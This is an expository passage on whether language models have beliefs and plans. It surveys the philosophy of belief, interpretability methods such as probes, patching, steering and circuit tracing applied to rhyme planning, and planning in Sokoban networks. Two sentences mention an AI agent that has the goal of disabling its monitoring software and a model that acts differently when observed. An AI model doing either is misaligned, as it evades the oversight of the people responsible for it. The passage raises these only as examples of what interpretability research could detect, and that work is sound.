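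Editing one fact in a model can also damage its knowledge of others. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) trained a model on invented facts about entities arranged in rings, and found the same rings in its internal representations. Changing one fact broke up the rings and made the model worse at other questions. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) suggests that language models of the time might not always have had editable beliefs. *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, a post on the 2026 blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that models store facts in distributed form, so an edit reshapes a whole region of activation space. All this is a problem for propositional modularity but doesn't refute it, because a crude edit could damage facts that a better method would leave alone.

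Even if nobody ever finds separate states, it wouldn't follow that there are no beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that quantum physics doesn't support our everyday picture of medium-sized objects, yet nobody concludes that there are no tables or chairs. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* makes a similar point about classical genetics. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule separates cases where the things a mistaken theory describes don't exist from cases where people were only wrong about what they are like. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets existed. People could likewise be wrong that beliefs are modular, even though beliefs exist.

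### When a pattern is enough

Daniel Dennett's position starts from prediction. If someone throws a brick at you, I can predict that you will duck. In principle, I could make the same prediction by tracing the light from the brick to your eye and the signals from your eye to your muscles, but nobody could finish the calculation. Instead, I treat you as a rational agent and predict that you will do what your beliefs and desires make sensible. Dennett calls treating a system this way the intentional stance. He contrasts it with the design stance, which relies on what a system is built to do, and the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics.

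In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains why he thinks beliefs are real if the intentional stance works. His example is a grid of 900 dots with alternating black and white bars, with some dots changed at random. One could describe the grid by listing the colour of every dot, or by writing "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these", which is shorter unless there are too many exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

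His larger example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell will be on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stay as it is if exactly two are, and go off otherwise. Some shapes crawl across the grid and others destroy them. In principle, someone could assemble such shapes into a general-purpose computer, which could then play chess. One estimate puts a self-copying version of the computer at about ten trillion cells. An observer could predict everything perfectly, but very slowly, by applying the rule to every cell. If the observer realised that the computer was playing chess, they could work out what a good move would be and predict that instead, and they would usually be right.

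Fodor would accept that such predictions work, but he would say they work because distinct structures inside the player's head underlie the messy behaviour. Dennett shows another possibility with striped pictures made by two programs. One printed perfect bars and then added noise. The other scattered dots more thickly in some places than in others, then repeatedly picked a small window and gave all the dots in it the majority colour. This gradually produced sharp edges, though the program never drew any. Dennett thinks beliefs might be like the second set of stripes, produced by many small processes, none of which contains the belief. He and Paul Churchland suspect that language makes beliefs seem more distinct, because a speaker has to choose definite words for a state that may be much less definite.

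Interpretationists such as Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a belief can be real whether or not it has an internal state of its own. They do need evidence that behaviour forms a stable pattern, and Goldstein and Levinstein think this is the requirement language models have most trouble meeting. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means.

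Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a different agent, so the one playing chess on Tuesday has no interest in Monday's poem. The second is that a single underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, may lead to different behaviour in different conversations. They find coding agents more promising, since these break a task into parts, test their work and try again when a plan fails. But an agent's goals come from a user's instructions, and its training may have left it with competing tendencies and no unified set of desires. They leave the question open, but expect it to be easier for representationalists, because researchers can see everything inside the model.

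### Solving for beliefs and desires

In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined a man called Karl. We know everything about Karl as a physical system, but nothing about what he believes, what he wants or what his words mean. The investigator's task is to start from the physical facts and, as Lewis wrote, "solve for the rest". Davidson had named this kind of project radical interpretation a year earlier, but he allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour, while Lewis also allowed facts about Karl's brain.

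Lewis said that interpreting Karl was not a real-life task, since nobody has that much information about a person. Chalmers observes that we nearly have that much about an AI system. He proposes a version of the problem that starts from the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment. He thinks a system can have propositional attitudes even if its architecture isn't built around them, so solving the problem would not require each belief to have a separate part of the network.

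The solution would be a thought log, the running record of a system's attitudes mentioned earlier. Part of a chess program's log might record that the program had the goal of winning, judged with 80% confidence that moving its queen to f8 would win, adopted the goal of making that move, and made it. A complete log could be infinitely long, because anything that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. So Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active, or the most significant ones, or those that answer a query. He would also like the log to show which attitudes led to which others, and which mechanisms were responsible, so that we could tell which belief a mechanical Clouseau had used.

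Nobody can do this yet, and Chalmers expects it to take decades. Sparse autoencoders can find things researchers weren't looking for, but these are mostly concepts rather than propositions. The method behind the Eiffel Tower experiment handles propositions, but only one at a time, and researchers have to choose each one in advance. A general method would also need what philosophers call a psychosemantics, a theory of which physical conditions amount to which attitudes, and so far they have only partial ones.

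### When several interpretations fit

There may be no single right log to produce. Sydney's walk to the fridge fits a desire for beer and a belief that there is beer inside, and it fits a desire for milk and a belief that there is milk inside equally well. Seeing what she takes out could settle this case. But W. V. Quine argued that even all the possible evidence would fit several conflicting interpretations of another person's language, and Davidson extended the idea to beliefs and desires.

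*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, applies this argument to thought logging. If incompatible sets of attitudes fit a system equally well, what goes into the log depends partly on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up the idea that attitudes are whatever makes best sense of a system, or find stricter constraints on what counts as making sense.

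How bad this would be depends on how the interpretations differ. Davidson compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature without contradiction. Dennett thought that the differences could be real. He imagines Brown and Jones, whose theories of what Ella believes and wants both predict most of what she does. Each man dismisses his failures as noise. But the theories fail on different occasions, and Brown may predict that Ella will kill herself when Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown turns out to be right, Jones may have the better record on other matters. Dennett holds that there may then be no further fact that settles which theory describes her real beliefs.

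Chalmers's paper supports one reply, which is that his interpreter has more information to use than Brown and Jones do. Theories that determine what a state represents from how the system uses it often leave several answers open, and Chalmers suggests combining use with the information the state carries. If Sydney has a state that reliably occurs when she has seen beer in the fridge, and that sends her there when she wants some, that state is unlikely to be a belief about milk. The environment can rule out more answers. On a widely held view, a person whose lakes and rivers contained some other clear liquid would not have beliefs about water, even if everything inside her head were the same as in ours.

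Chalmers doesn't require every question about what a model believes to have a definite answer. When a model's judgment changes with the wording of the prompt, he is willing to say that it has no stable belief, and to treat the case like those in which people only half believe something.

None of this proves that exactly one log will survive, but a log could be useful without being unique. If every acceptable log of an AI agent included the goal of disabling its monitoring software, it wouldn't much matter if the logs differed on its beliefs about the weather. Researchers also have an advantage over Brown and Jones, who see Ella's life only once. They can restart a network from the same state, put it in a situation where the two theories make different predictions, and examine any internal activity that was noise under either theory. Dennett would rightly say that they had then moved from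 the intentional stance to the design or physical stance, but that isn't a reason to avoid these experiments.

### Clever horses and electric fish

Whether to start with a system's internal workings or with its behaviour is partly a practical question. *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) argues for starting with the internal workings. The paper responds to Microsoft researchers who in 2023 gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychology and concluded that it showed signs of general intelligence. When a child or a crow passes such a test, we already know that its brain resembles an adult human's in relevant ways, which helps to rule out mimicry, but we have no such knowledge about a language model.

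Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Germany in the early twentieth century, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was picking up unintended cues from the people around him. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would be harder to expose. It stores a sensible reply to every possible turn in a conversation, and it only looks up its answers. Its conversation would be as good as a person's, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that the right behaviour is sufficient for having beliefs.

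Grzankowski borrows an account from Fred Dretske to ask whether a system uses its internal states because of what they mean. Suppose a state in an animal's brain reliably occurs when there is fruit overhead. If the animal learns to reach up whenever the state occurs, and learns this because the state indicates fruit, then the state represents fruit and its meaning helps explain the reaching. Training could likewise give a state in a network a meaning that helps explain the network's behavior. Researchers need to look inside the network to find out whether this has happened.

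Block's machine is only a thought experiment, however, and investigators exposed Clever Hans without looking inside him. They put blinders on him and had people who did not know the answers question him. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think interpretability researchers neglect this kind of evidence. They say researchers commonly list the functions of belief, find an internal state that performs them, and call it a belief, but that the usual tests are too narrow to rule out alternatives.

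One alternative to belief is what Bratman calls acceptance. An engineer designing a bridge may assume that every lorry will be overloaded without believing it. Her assumption guides what she does and fits with her other assumptions, as a belief would. To tell the difference, we'd have to see whether she drops it when the stakes are lower or the task changes. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones in a single setting can't distinguish acceptance from belief.

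Friedman and Duede compare the situation to neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that studying circuits without studying behaviour misleads researchers. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field, and they adjust it when another fish's field interferes. Researchers had studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. When they watched fish catching prey, they realised that such signals mainly had to do with communication, and that prey produced much more local ones. They then tried local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

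For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training, the prompts, the available tools and how much earlier conversation the model has access to. They don't want to abandon internal methods, but they doubt these will provide most of the answer. I agree that a claim about belief needs evidence from many contexts, but this doesn't make behaviour the better guide. Researchers could read the activations while varying the stakes. Behaviour can also mislead, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge, because a model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it.

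### What could change each side's mind

The strongest evidence for representationalism would be a state that researchers could add or remove on its own, that the model used on some occasions and not on others, and that led to different actions when the model's goals changed. Repeated failure to find such states in a system that behaved very much as if it had beliefs would count against representationalism. Representationalists could blame the methods, which is reasonable while the methods are improving. They could also say that the system has no beliefs, but this would become less attractive the better researchers could predict its behavior with the intentional stance.

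Interpretationists can accept almost any discovery about mechanism. They would have to retract a particular claim about a system if its behaviour stopped making sense in new situations. Finding a lookup table like Block's would challenge the view itself more, because the pattern in behaviour would be intact but many people would still deny that the system had beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues said that a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument. The Churchlands' broader prediction depends instead on a description of brains or networks that people can use and that predicts behaviour better than talk of beliefs and goals does. A full list of activations and weights would not qualify, because people could not use it. Dennett offered to discuss odds with anyone who wanted to bet on a replacement for talk of beliefs and goals.

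The answer may also vary within a single network. A model might have a separable state for the goal it is pursuing, while its knowledge of geography is so entangled that nobody can change one fact without disturbing others. Fodor would then be right about the goal, and Ramsey and colleagues would be right that the knowledge of geography is not modular.

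## How do researchers test a claim that some part of a network carries a plan?

Researchers can test whether a network has a separate state for a particular plan. Suppose someone claims that the activations at the line break in the carrot couplet carry a plan to end on "rabbit". Researchers can read those activations, delete them, swap them for others, push them in a chosen direction, or trace their effects through the rest of the network. Reading them supports the weakest claim and tracing their effects can support the strongest, but this order is only rough, because a simple method with good controls can be more convincing than an elaborate one without them.

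### Reading activations with a probe

A linear probe takes the activations at one position and layer and predicts something from them, such as the word that will end the next line. If **h** is the list of activations, the probe computes

probabilities = softmax(*W***h** + **b**)

Here *W* is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer, and **b** is a list of constants. Multiplying *W* by **h** and adding **b** gives each answer a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers run the model on many examples, record its activations and the word it eventually writes, and adjust *W* and **b** until the probe predicts well. They then test the probe on new examples.

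However, a probe can learn the task by itself. If the activations identify the last word of the first line, a powerful enough probe could memorise that "grab it" goes with "rabbit", even if the model had not yet computed a rhyme. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also made a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels. A probe could do well on this task only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

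A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two seemed equally good at finding parts of speech, but the probe with a hidden layer could learn meaningless labels almost as well as real ones. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second but more selective on the second, so the layer with the best accuracy may just be the one where words are easiest to identify.

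*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but a control task gives it the same label every time. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probe read from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe, and selectivity doesn't cleanly separate the two. Low selectivity is still a useful warning because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, it means we can't tell whether the probe relied on the property it was supposed to find.

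Even a highly selective probe may read information that the model barely uses. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a simple story and asked for another sentence introducing a new animal. They trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict which of four animals the model would choose. For Llama-3 8B, the probe reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. They then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested this way, the different animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, so the activations at that token did little to determine the choice. This result doesn't rule out planning, because the models might have kept relevant information at several positions.

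### Deleting activations

Researchers can ablate a component by removing its contribution, then check whether the network's behaviour changes. The simplest method sets the component's activations to zero, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider it slightly more principled to use the component's average activation over many inputs. Researchers can also ablate a single feature by setting it to zero, calculating how much that changes the layer's output, and adding the difference to the real output.

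If a model stops writing "rabbit" after an ablation, the deleted activations affected the output, but they didn't necessarily carry a plan. Activations carry many kinds of information at once. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", for example, its activations also reflect that the sentence is in English and concerns a location. Deleting some of them could spoil the answer by removing any of this information.

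Hanna and Ameisen studied features in Qwen-3 models that mark the end of a line of verse. When they strongly suppressed these features at the end of the first line, most of the models rhymed less than 20% of the couplets they had previously rhymed correctly. The features seem to help attention heads find where the rhyme is, but they don't represent any particular rhyme. Someone who saw only the drop in rhyming might have mistaken them for a plan.

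### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching is more precise, because it replaces activations with others that differ in a known way. *Where's the Plan?* uses pairs of prompts such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". The researchers run the model on the "fear" prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the "fright" prompt, but overwrite the activations at one position and layer with the saved ones. After one such patch, a model ended its second line with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear" rather than "fright". Repeating this at other positions and layers shows where a patch can change the rhyme.

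Patching can only find components that respond to a difference between the two prompts. Both prompts here are first lines of poems, so swapping activations between them can't identify the components that recognise poetry. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a prompt about the Colosseum. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, whereas using an Italian translation of the original prompt finds components that deal with the language.

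The location of the patch also matters. In the "fear" example, the researchers made the swap at the word itself, in one of the first layers. That is nearly the same as editing the prompt, so it shows little more than that the rhyme depends on the word it must match. A patch at the line break would be better evidence of a plan, because the line break is the same in both prompts and any difference there must come from something the model computed.

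An ordinary patch can affect everything the network does afterwards. *Path patching* restricts the change to a chosen route. If component A affects the output, it may do so only through component B, or it may also act directly while B adjusts the strength of the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, but path patching can distinguish them.

*Where's the Plan?* describes a two-stage version. The researchers first swapped only the activations at the rhyme word and recorded what certain attention heads then passed to the line break. They then ran the original prompt, replacing only those heads' outputs with the recorded ones. In Gemma-3 27B, a Google model, replacing the outputs of five heads produced the other rhyme in 57% of samples, compared with 63% when all the activations at the line break were replaced in the best single layer. This shows that the heads can carry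 the rhyme to the line break, but not that the model uses it to choose the words leading up to the next rhyme.

### Steering with an average difference

Patching uses activations from one particular prompt, which may carry over details that have nothing to do with the rhyme. Steering can average such details out. To steer from one rhyme towards another, researchers calculate

**v** = (mean of **h** on lines with the new rhyme) − (mean of **h** on lines with the old rhyme)

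and then replace **h** with **h** + *α***v** while the model is running. The number *α* sets the strength.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) calculated a steering direction for each rhyme by averaging over 85 first lines, then tested it on 20 others. They used a strength of 1.5 and changed only one token. Because the lines varied, a direction that works on new lines probably reflects what lines with that rhyme have in common. Steering needs more data than patching, however. *Where's the Plan?* reached the same conclusions about three models with both methods, but needed 1,000 recorded runs to calculate its steering directions and only five pairs of prompts for its main patching results.

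Maar and colleagues chose the layer and position where steering had the most effect. This is reasonable when looking for a plan, but it means the reported effects are the best the method achieved. A more basic problem is that steering shows how a network responds to a change, which may differ from how it works when nobody interferes. *Where's the Plan?* raises this problem about its own patches, and says further tests would help to show whether the model normally reads the rhyme information at the line break or whether that information has an effect only when someone inserts it.

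### How much of an effect does a component carry?

Once an intervention works, researchers can ask how much of its effect passes through a particular component. They compare three runs: one with no intervention, one with steering, and one in which only the component behaves as it would under steering. The share of the effect that the component recovers is

recovered effect = (patched − baseline) / (steered − baseline)

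Maar and colleagues calculated this for Gemma2 9B on a couplet that begins "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". Without steering, the model favoured "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they steered it at the line break towards words that rhyme with "rain", it favoured "sun and rain" in place of "every trick". They suspected that two attention heads carried the rhyme forward, so they ran the model without steering but gave those two heads their activations from the steered run.

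They measured the effect using logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The logit for "sun" minus the logit for "every" was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering, and 4.61 when they patched only the two heads. The recovered effect was therefore

(4.61 − (−2.6)) / (5.48 − (−2.6)) = 7.21 / 8.08 = 0.89

or 89%. In terms of probabilities, the unsteered model favoured "every" over "sun" by about 13 to 1. Patching the two heads made it favour "sun" by about 100 to 1, and full steering by about 240 to 1. Both words come before the rhyme, so this result bears on backward planning as well as on the choice of the last word.

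The percentage measures a share of steering's effect, which may be larger or smaller than the effect of the model's own plan. The percentages for different components can also add up to more than 100%. Patching a group of later MLP layers, for example, also recovered almost the whole effect, because those layers process the heads' output. Even when the percentage is high, the model may still prefer its original word. Patching the heads recovered between 59% and 93% of the effect in the four couplets that Maar and colleagues analysed. In the couplet with 66%, the logit difference rose from −4.94 to −1.07, which still favoured the original word.

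### Tracing a circuit with transcoders

Patching can show that the activations at the line break matter, but not what they represent or which later steps they affect. Transcoders help with both. From an MLP's input **h**, a transcoder computes its feature activations **z** and a predicted output:

**z** = *f*(*W*₁**h** + **b**₁)

predicted output = *W*₂**z** + **b**₂

Training pushes the prediction towards the MLP's real output while keeping most of the entries in **z** at zero.

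Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs in a small language model with a transcoder whose features can contribute to every later layer. The replacement agreed with the original about the most likely next token on half of their test prompts, from which they had excluded easy cases. To study a single prompt more closely, they correct the replacement so that it matches the original exactly. They add whatever the transcoder missed at each layer as an "error node", and they fix how much attention each head pays to each token. The effects of features on one another then become simple sums. The strength of the link from feature *s* to feature *t* is

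*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a*(*s*) is how active *s* is and *w*(*s* → *t*) is how much each unit of that activity adds to the input of *t*. An attribution graph consists of these links, usually after researchers have removed the ones that matter least to the output.

The corrected version always gives the original's output on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the graph describes the mechanism correctly. Graphs can also miss the step researchers most want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active just after option B, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step depended on where the attention heads read from, and the method takes that as given. A graph for a couplet could similarly trace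 "rabbit" to the line break without explaining why the heads read from there. Error nodes leave a similar gap, since nobody can interpret them or trace where they came from.

Researchers treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features and compared the effects on later features with the influence their graphs predicted, finding a correlation of 0.72. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers, which matters for plans that take effect through a long chain of steps.

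Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped features before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust the labels to suit the results. They warn that some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is guaranteed, because their interventions hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, which forces the effects on features before that layer to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

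### Testing a whole causal model

The claim that a language model plans its rhymes implies a simple causal model in which the first line leads to a planned word, and that word affects both the last word of the second line and the words leading up to it. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed *causal abstraction* to test whether a network's computation fits such a model.

Researchers first match each variable in the causal model to part of the network. They might match "planned word" to the activations at the line break in a particular layer. They then take two inputs, such as a line ending in "grab it" and a line ending in "light", and use the causal model to work out what should happen if the first input had the planned word of the second. The line that follows should end on a word like "night", and the words before it should suit that ending, even though the first line still ends in "grab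 it". To test this prediction, researchers run the network on the first input and replace the matching activations with those from the second, which is called an *interchange intervention*. They repeat this over many pairs of inputs, and the score is the proportion of pairs in which the network does what the causal model predicts.

The swap is activation patching, and Heimersheim and Nanda list "interchange intervention" as another name for it. The test is more demanding than a swap alone because the causal model predicts the result for every pair, including pairs where nothing should change. If two different first lines lead to the same planned word, swapping their activations should leave the ending alone. A crude patch that carried over everything about the other poem might fail this test.

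Lindsey and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they swapped Texas features for California ones. A full test is easier for questions about state capitals, which have one right answer, than for poetry, where many lines could suit the same ending. A high score applies only to the kinds of input the researchers tried, and a different causal model might score equally well.

### Ruling out duller explanations

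Almost any large change to a network's activations will change its output, so a study needs comparisons, such as intervening on random features. When Hanna and Ameisen tested features for planned words such as "accountant", they also tested an equal number of randomly chosen features active at the same position. Ablating the random features (setting them to zero) occasionally made the model's grammar worse, so a drop in performance after ablation is not very strong evidence on its own. But amplifying the planning features improved the grammar, while amplifying the random ones didn't.

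For patching, the equivalent is to insert activations unrelated to the hypothesis. *Where's the Plan?* tried a list of zeros and activations from a sentence about warm weather and singing birds. Both produced the target rhyme rarely or never. In two models, patches from a line with that rhyme produced it in 90% and 96% of samples at the best layer. This makes it unlikely that the rhyme changed just because the patch disrupted the network.

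Researchers should also try the same intervention at other positions. If adding a "green" feature made the model end the line with "green" wherever they added it, the feature might just promote the word and have no connection with planning. Lindsey and colleagues found an effect only at the line break.

Researchers can check a probe's results on couplets against results on ordinary text. *Where's the Plan?* reports that probes trained to predict later words in ordinary passages did no better at eight tokens ahead than guessing from how common each word is. Eight tokens is about the average distance from the line break to the rhyme. A probe that does much better on couplets is therefore using information that isn't present in all text, though that information might be only the sound of the first line's last word.

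Researchers also need to check for backward planning, in which the planned word shapes the words before it. Maar and colleagues do this by removing the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second line, then asking the model to finish what remains, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". This removes the word the model had to rhyme with. If the model still produces "trick" or another word with the right rhyme more often than chance, the earlier words must lead towards that rhyme. They estimate chance from how often the model ends such lines with the other rhymes in their dataset. Showing only that steering changed the earlier words would be weaker evidence, because models vary their wording anyway when they sample words from their predicted probabilities. Hanna and Ameisen therefore used that variation as a baseline.

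A feature for "accountant" might also change an earlier word by directly raising the score of "an". To check, Hanna and Ameisen amplified the feature while holding all others fixed. The effect was much weaker than when the others could change, which suggests that the feature mostly acts through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an".

The number of prompts matters too. The main patching results in *Where's the Plan?* rest on 100 samples, but these came from only five pairs of prompts, and results varied from pair to pair. The paper accounts for this variation in its 95% interval for the line break, which runs from 48% to 78% around a result of 63%. Researchers who search every layer and position for the largest effect should test the one they find on new prompts, because the largest of many noisy results is usually partly due to chance.

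### Why "necessary" and "sufficient" can mislead

Researchers often describe patching results in terms of sufficiency and necessity. They call the prompt that produces the behaviour "clean" and the altered prompt "corrupted". They call a component sufficient if copying its activations from the clean run into the corrupted run restores the behaviour, and necessary if copying its activations from the corrupted run into the clean run breaks the behaviour. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses these labels for its two main kinds of patching.

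Heimersheim and Nanda show that either test can miss important components. Suppose a model writes "rabbit" only when one component supplies the rhyme and another supplies the link with carrots. Breaking either one spoils the ending, but restoring only one doesn't fix it, so neither looks sufficient. If instead two heads can each carry the rhyme forward alone, breaking one does nothing, so neither looks necessary, although the model needs at least one of them.

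Real networks have backups like this. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", certain attention heads help a language model answer "Mary". When researchers ablate one of them, other heads that normally do little partly replace it. One study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite found that such backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. If a component normally adds *X* to a word's logit, ablating it would then reduce the logit by only 0.3*X*. Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity too strict a requirement because they often find several mechanisms contributing to the same result in parallel.

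Calling a component "sufficient" can make it seem more important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back the right answer, but only because its restored activation already reflects the information the head copied. For the same reason, restoring the last layer at the final position would bring back almost any behaviour without showing that the plan is there.

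In neuroscience, *Causal Circuit Explanations of Behavior* argues that it is at best misleading to say that a "necessary and sufficient" circuit explains a behaviour. It quotes the philosopher Ernest Nagel's example of a woman who turns on the lights. Flicking the switch isn't sufficient, because many other conditions also have to hold. A cause isn't always necessary either, since there may be other ways to produce the effect. Nagel suggested calling such causes "contingently necessary". Claims about neural networks have the same problem, so it is clearer to state how much the output changed when researchers changed particular activations on particular prompts, with everything else working normally.

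Both words are even less reliable when an intervention puts the network into a state it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common methods do this. Sometimes it is harmless, but the unusual activations can also set off normally inactive pathways and produce exactly the behaviour the researchers expected. The hypothesis then looks confirmed, although the network doesn't usually work that way.

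Strong interventions are the riskiest. To change a rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features for the new rhyme by 7 and those for the old one by −3. Lindsey and colleagues needed six times the natural activation to make a model give a synonym when the prompt asked for an opposite. Patching is usually safer because it uses activations from a real run, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that they may not fit the context they are pasted into. It recommends checking that different tests agree. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler version of the circuit should preserve it, and these results should hold on new examples. Backups can make a real circuit fail the ablation test, so one failure doesn't rule a circuit out. But a claim supported by only one kind of intervention is much weaker than one supported by several.

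### Questions to ask about any such claim

- Did the researchers change the activations, or only read them?
- Did they say in advance what each change should do, and where it should do nothing?
- How large was the effect with random features, at other positions, or with activations from unrelated text?
- Did the earlier words change in a way that made the planned word fit better?
- If a component recovered some percentage of an effect, what was the effect, and on how many separate prompts?
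- Did they choose the layer and position using the same prompts they report results for?
- Could a backup have hidden a component that matters, or could a very strong intervention have made one matter that normally doesn't?
- Would something simpler than a plan, such as recognising that the text is a poem, explain the results equally well?

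## Do networks that play games plan their moves internally?

Ordinary chess programs plan because programmers wrote code that tries a move, works out the position that would follow, tries the replies and compares the results. Some neural networks play games well without such code. They take in a board and output a move, so if they plan, they learned to do it in training, and the plan must be somewhere in their activations. Plans are easier to look for in games than in poetry, because the rules fix what each move leads to, and a position often has one best continuation that researchers can compare with the activations.

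Researchers have studied two game-playing networks especially closely, one that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and one that is part of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero.

### Pushing boxes without a model of the game

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. Researchers often use the game to study planning because a careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the player notices.

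In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network design that is very good at Sokoban. The network learns by trial and error. Researchers call its training model-free because it isn't given a model of what its moves will do. In the version described below, it gains 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

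The DRC is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries activations over from one step of the game to the next. It has three layers and runs through all three of them three times before each move. The activations that each layer carries over are arranged in 32 channels, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. To update a square, the layer combines the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours using small tables of weights called kernels. It applies the same kernels everywhere on the board, and each application can move information by only one square.

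Even before anyone examined its internals, the DRC's behavior suggested that it planned. Showing the DRC the first board ten times before it moved gave it extra time to compute and raised its solve rate by 4.7%. But extra computation might also help a network that relied on complicated rules of thumb.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) sets three conditions for planning. The agent has to form plans, defined as sequences of possible future actions, and evaluate them by predicting their consequences. The plans also have to influence what the agent does.

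To look for plans, the researchers trained linear probes on a DRC's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which side. The best probes needed only the 32 activations at that square, and they did far better than probes given the board but not the activations. So most of the computation behind the predictions happened in the network rather than in the probe. When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

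They then built levels with a short route and a long one. They added vectors from the probes to the activations to mark the short route as one the agent would never take and to steer the agent towards the long one. With vectors added in the third layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for vectors from untrained probes. In the first layer, the effect on boxes was weaker, at 56.2% compared with 31.5% for untrained probes.

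The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker. It consisted largely of examples in which the arrows led towards one target and then switched to another, and the finding that the decoded plans improved when the agent had to stand still for five steps. Bush and colleagues suggested from similar pictures that the network searches forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), which also used probes on a DRC, objects that the levels Bush and colleagues used for such tests were mostly too simple to need long-term planning. Its own tests used hard levels that a player can't solve greedily.

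AI research agents have since attempted the same investigation. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, without giving them the answers or web access. The agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings that Du and Chung had extracted from the study by Bush and colleagues. They were good at finding suitable things to probe for, but struggled with interventions and deeper explanations, and they missed that the network searches from both ends. Reading a plan from the activations seems to be easier than explaining how the network arrives at it.

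### Path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, took on the harder part. They studied a different DRC from the one Bush and colleagues had trained, and found that they didn't need probes to see its plans. Many individual channels already stand for a direction of movement. In a channel for pushing right, for example, a square has a high value if the agent is going to push a box right from there. They call these *path channels*. After inspecting all 96 channels by hand, they sorted them as follows:

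| Group | Channels | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Where the agent will push boxes in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Where the agent will walk in one direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Movements in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move only |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly the targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Nothing the researchers could identify |

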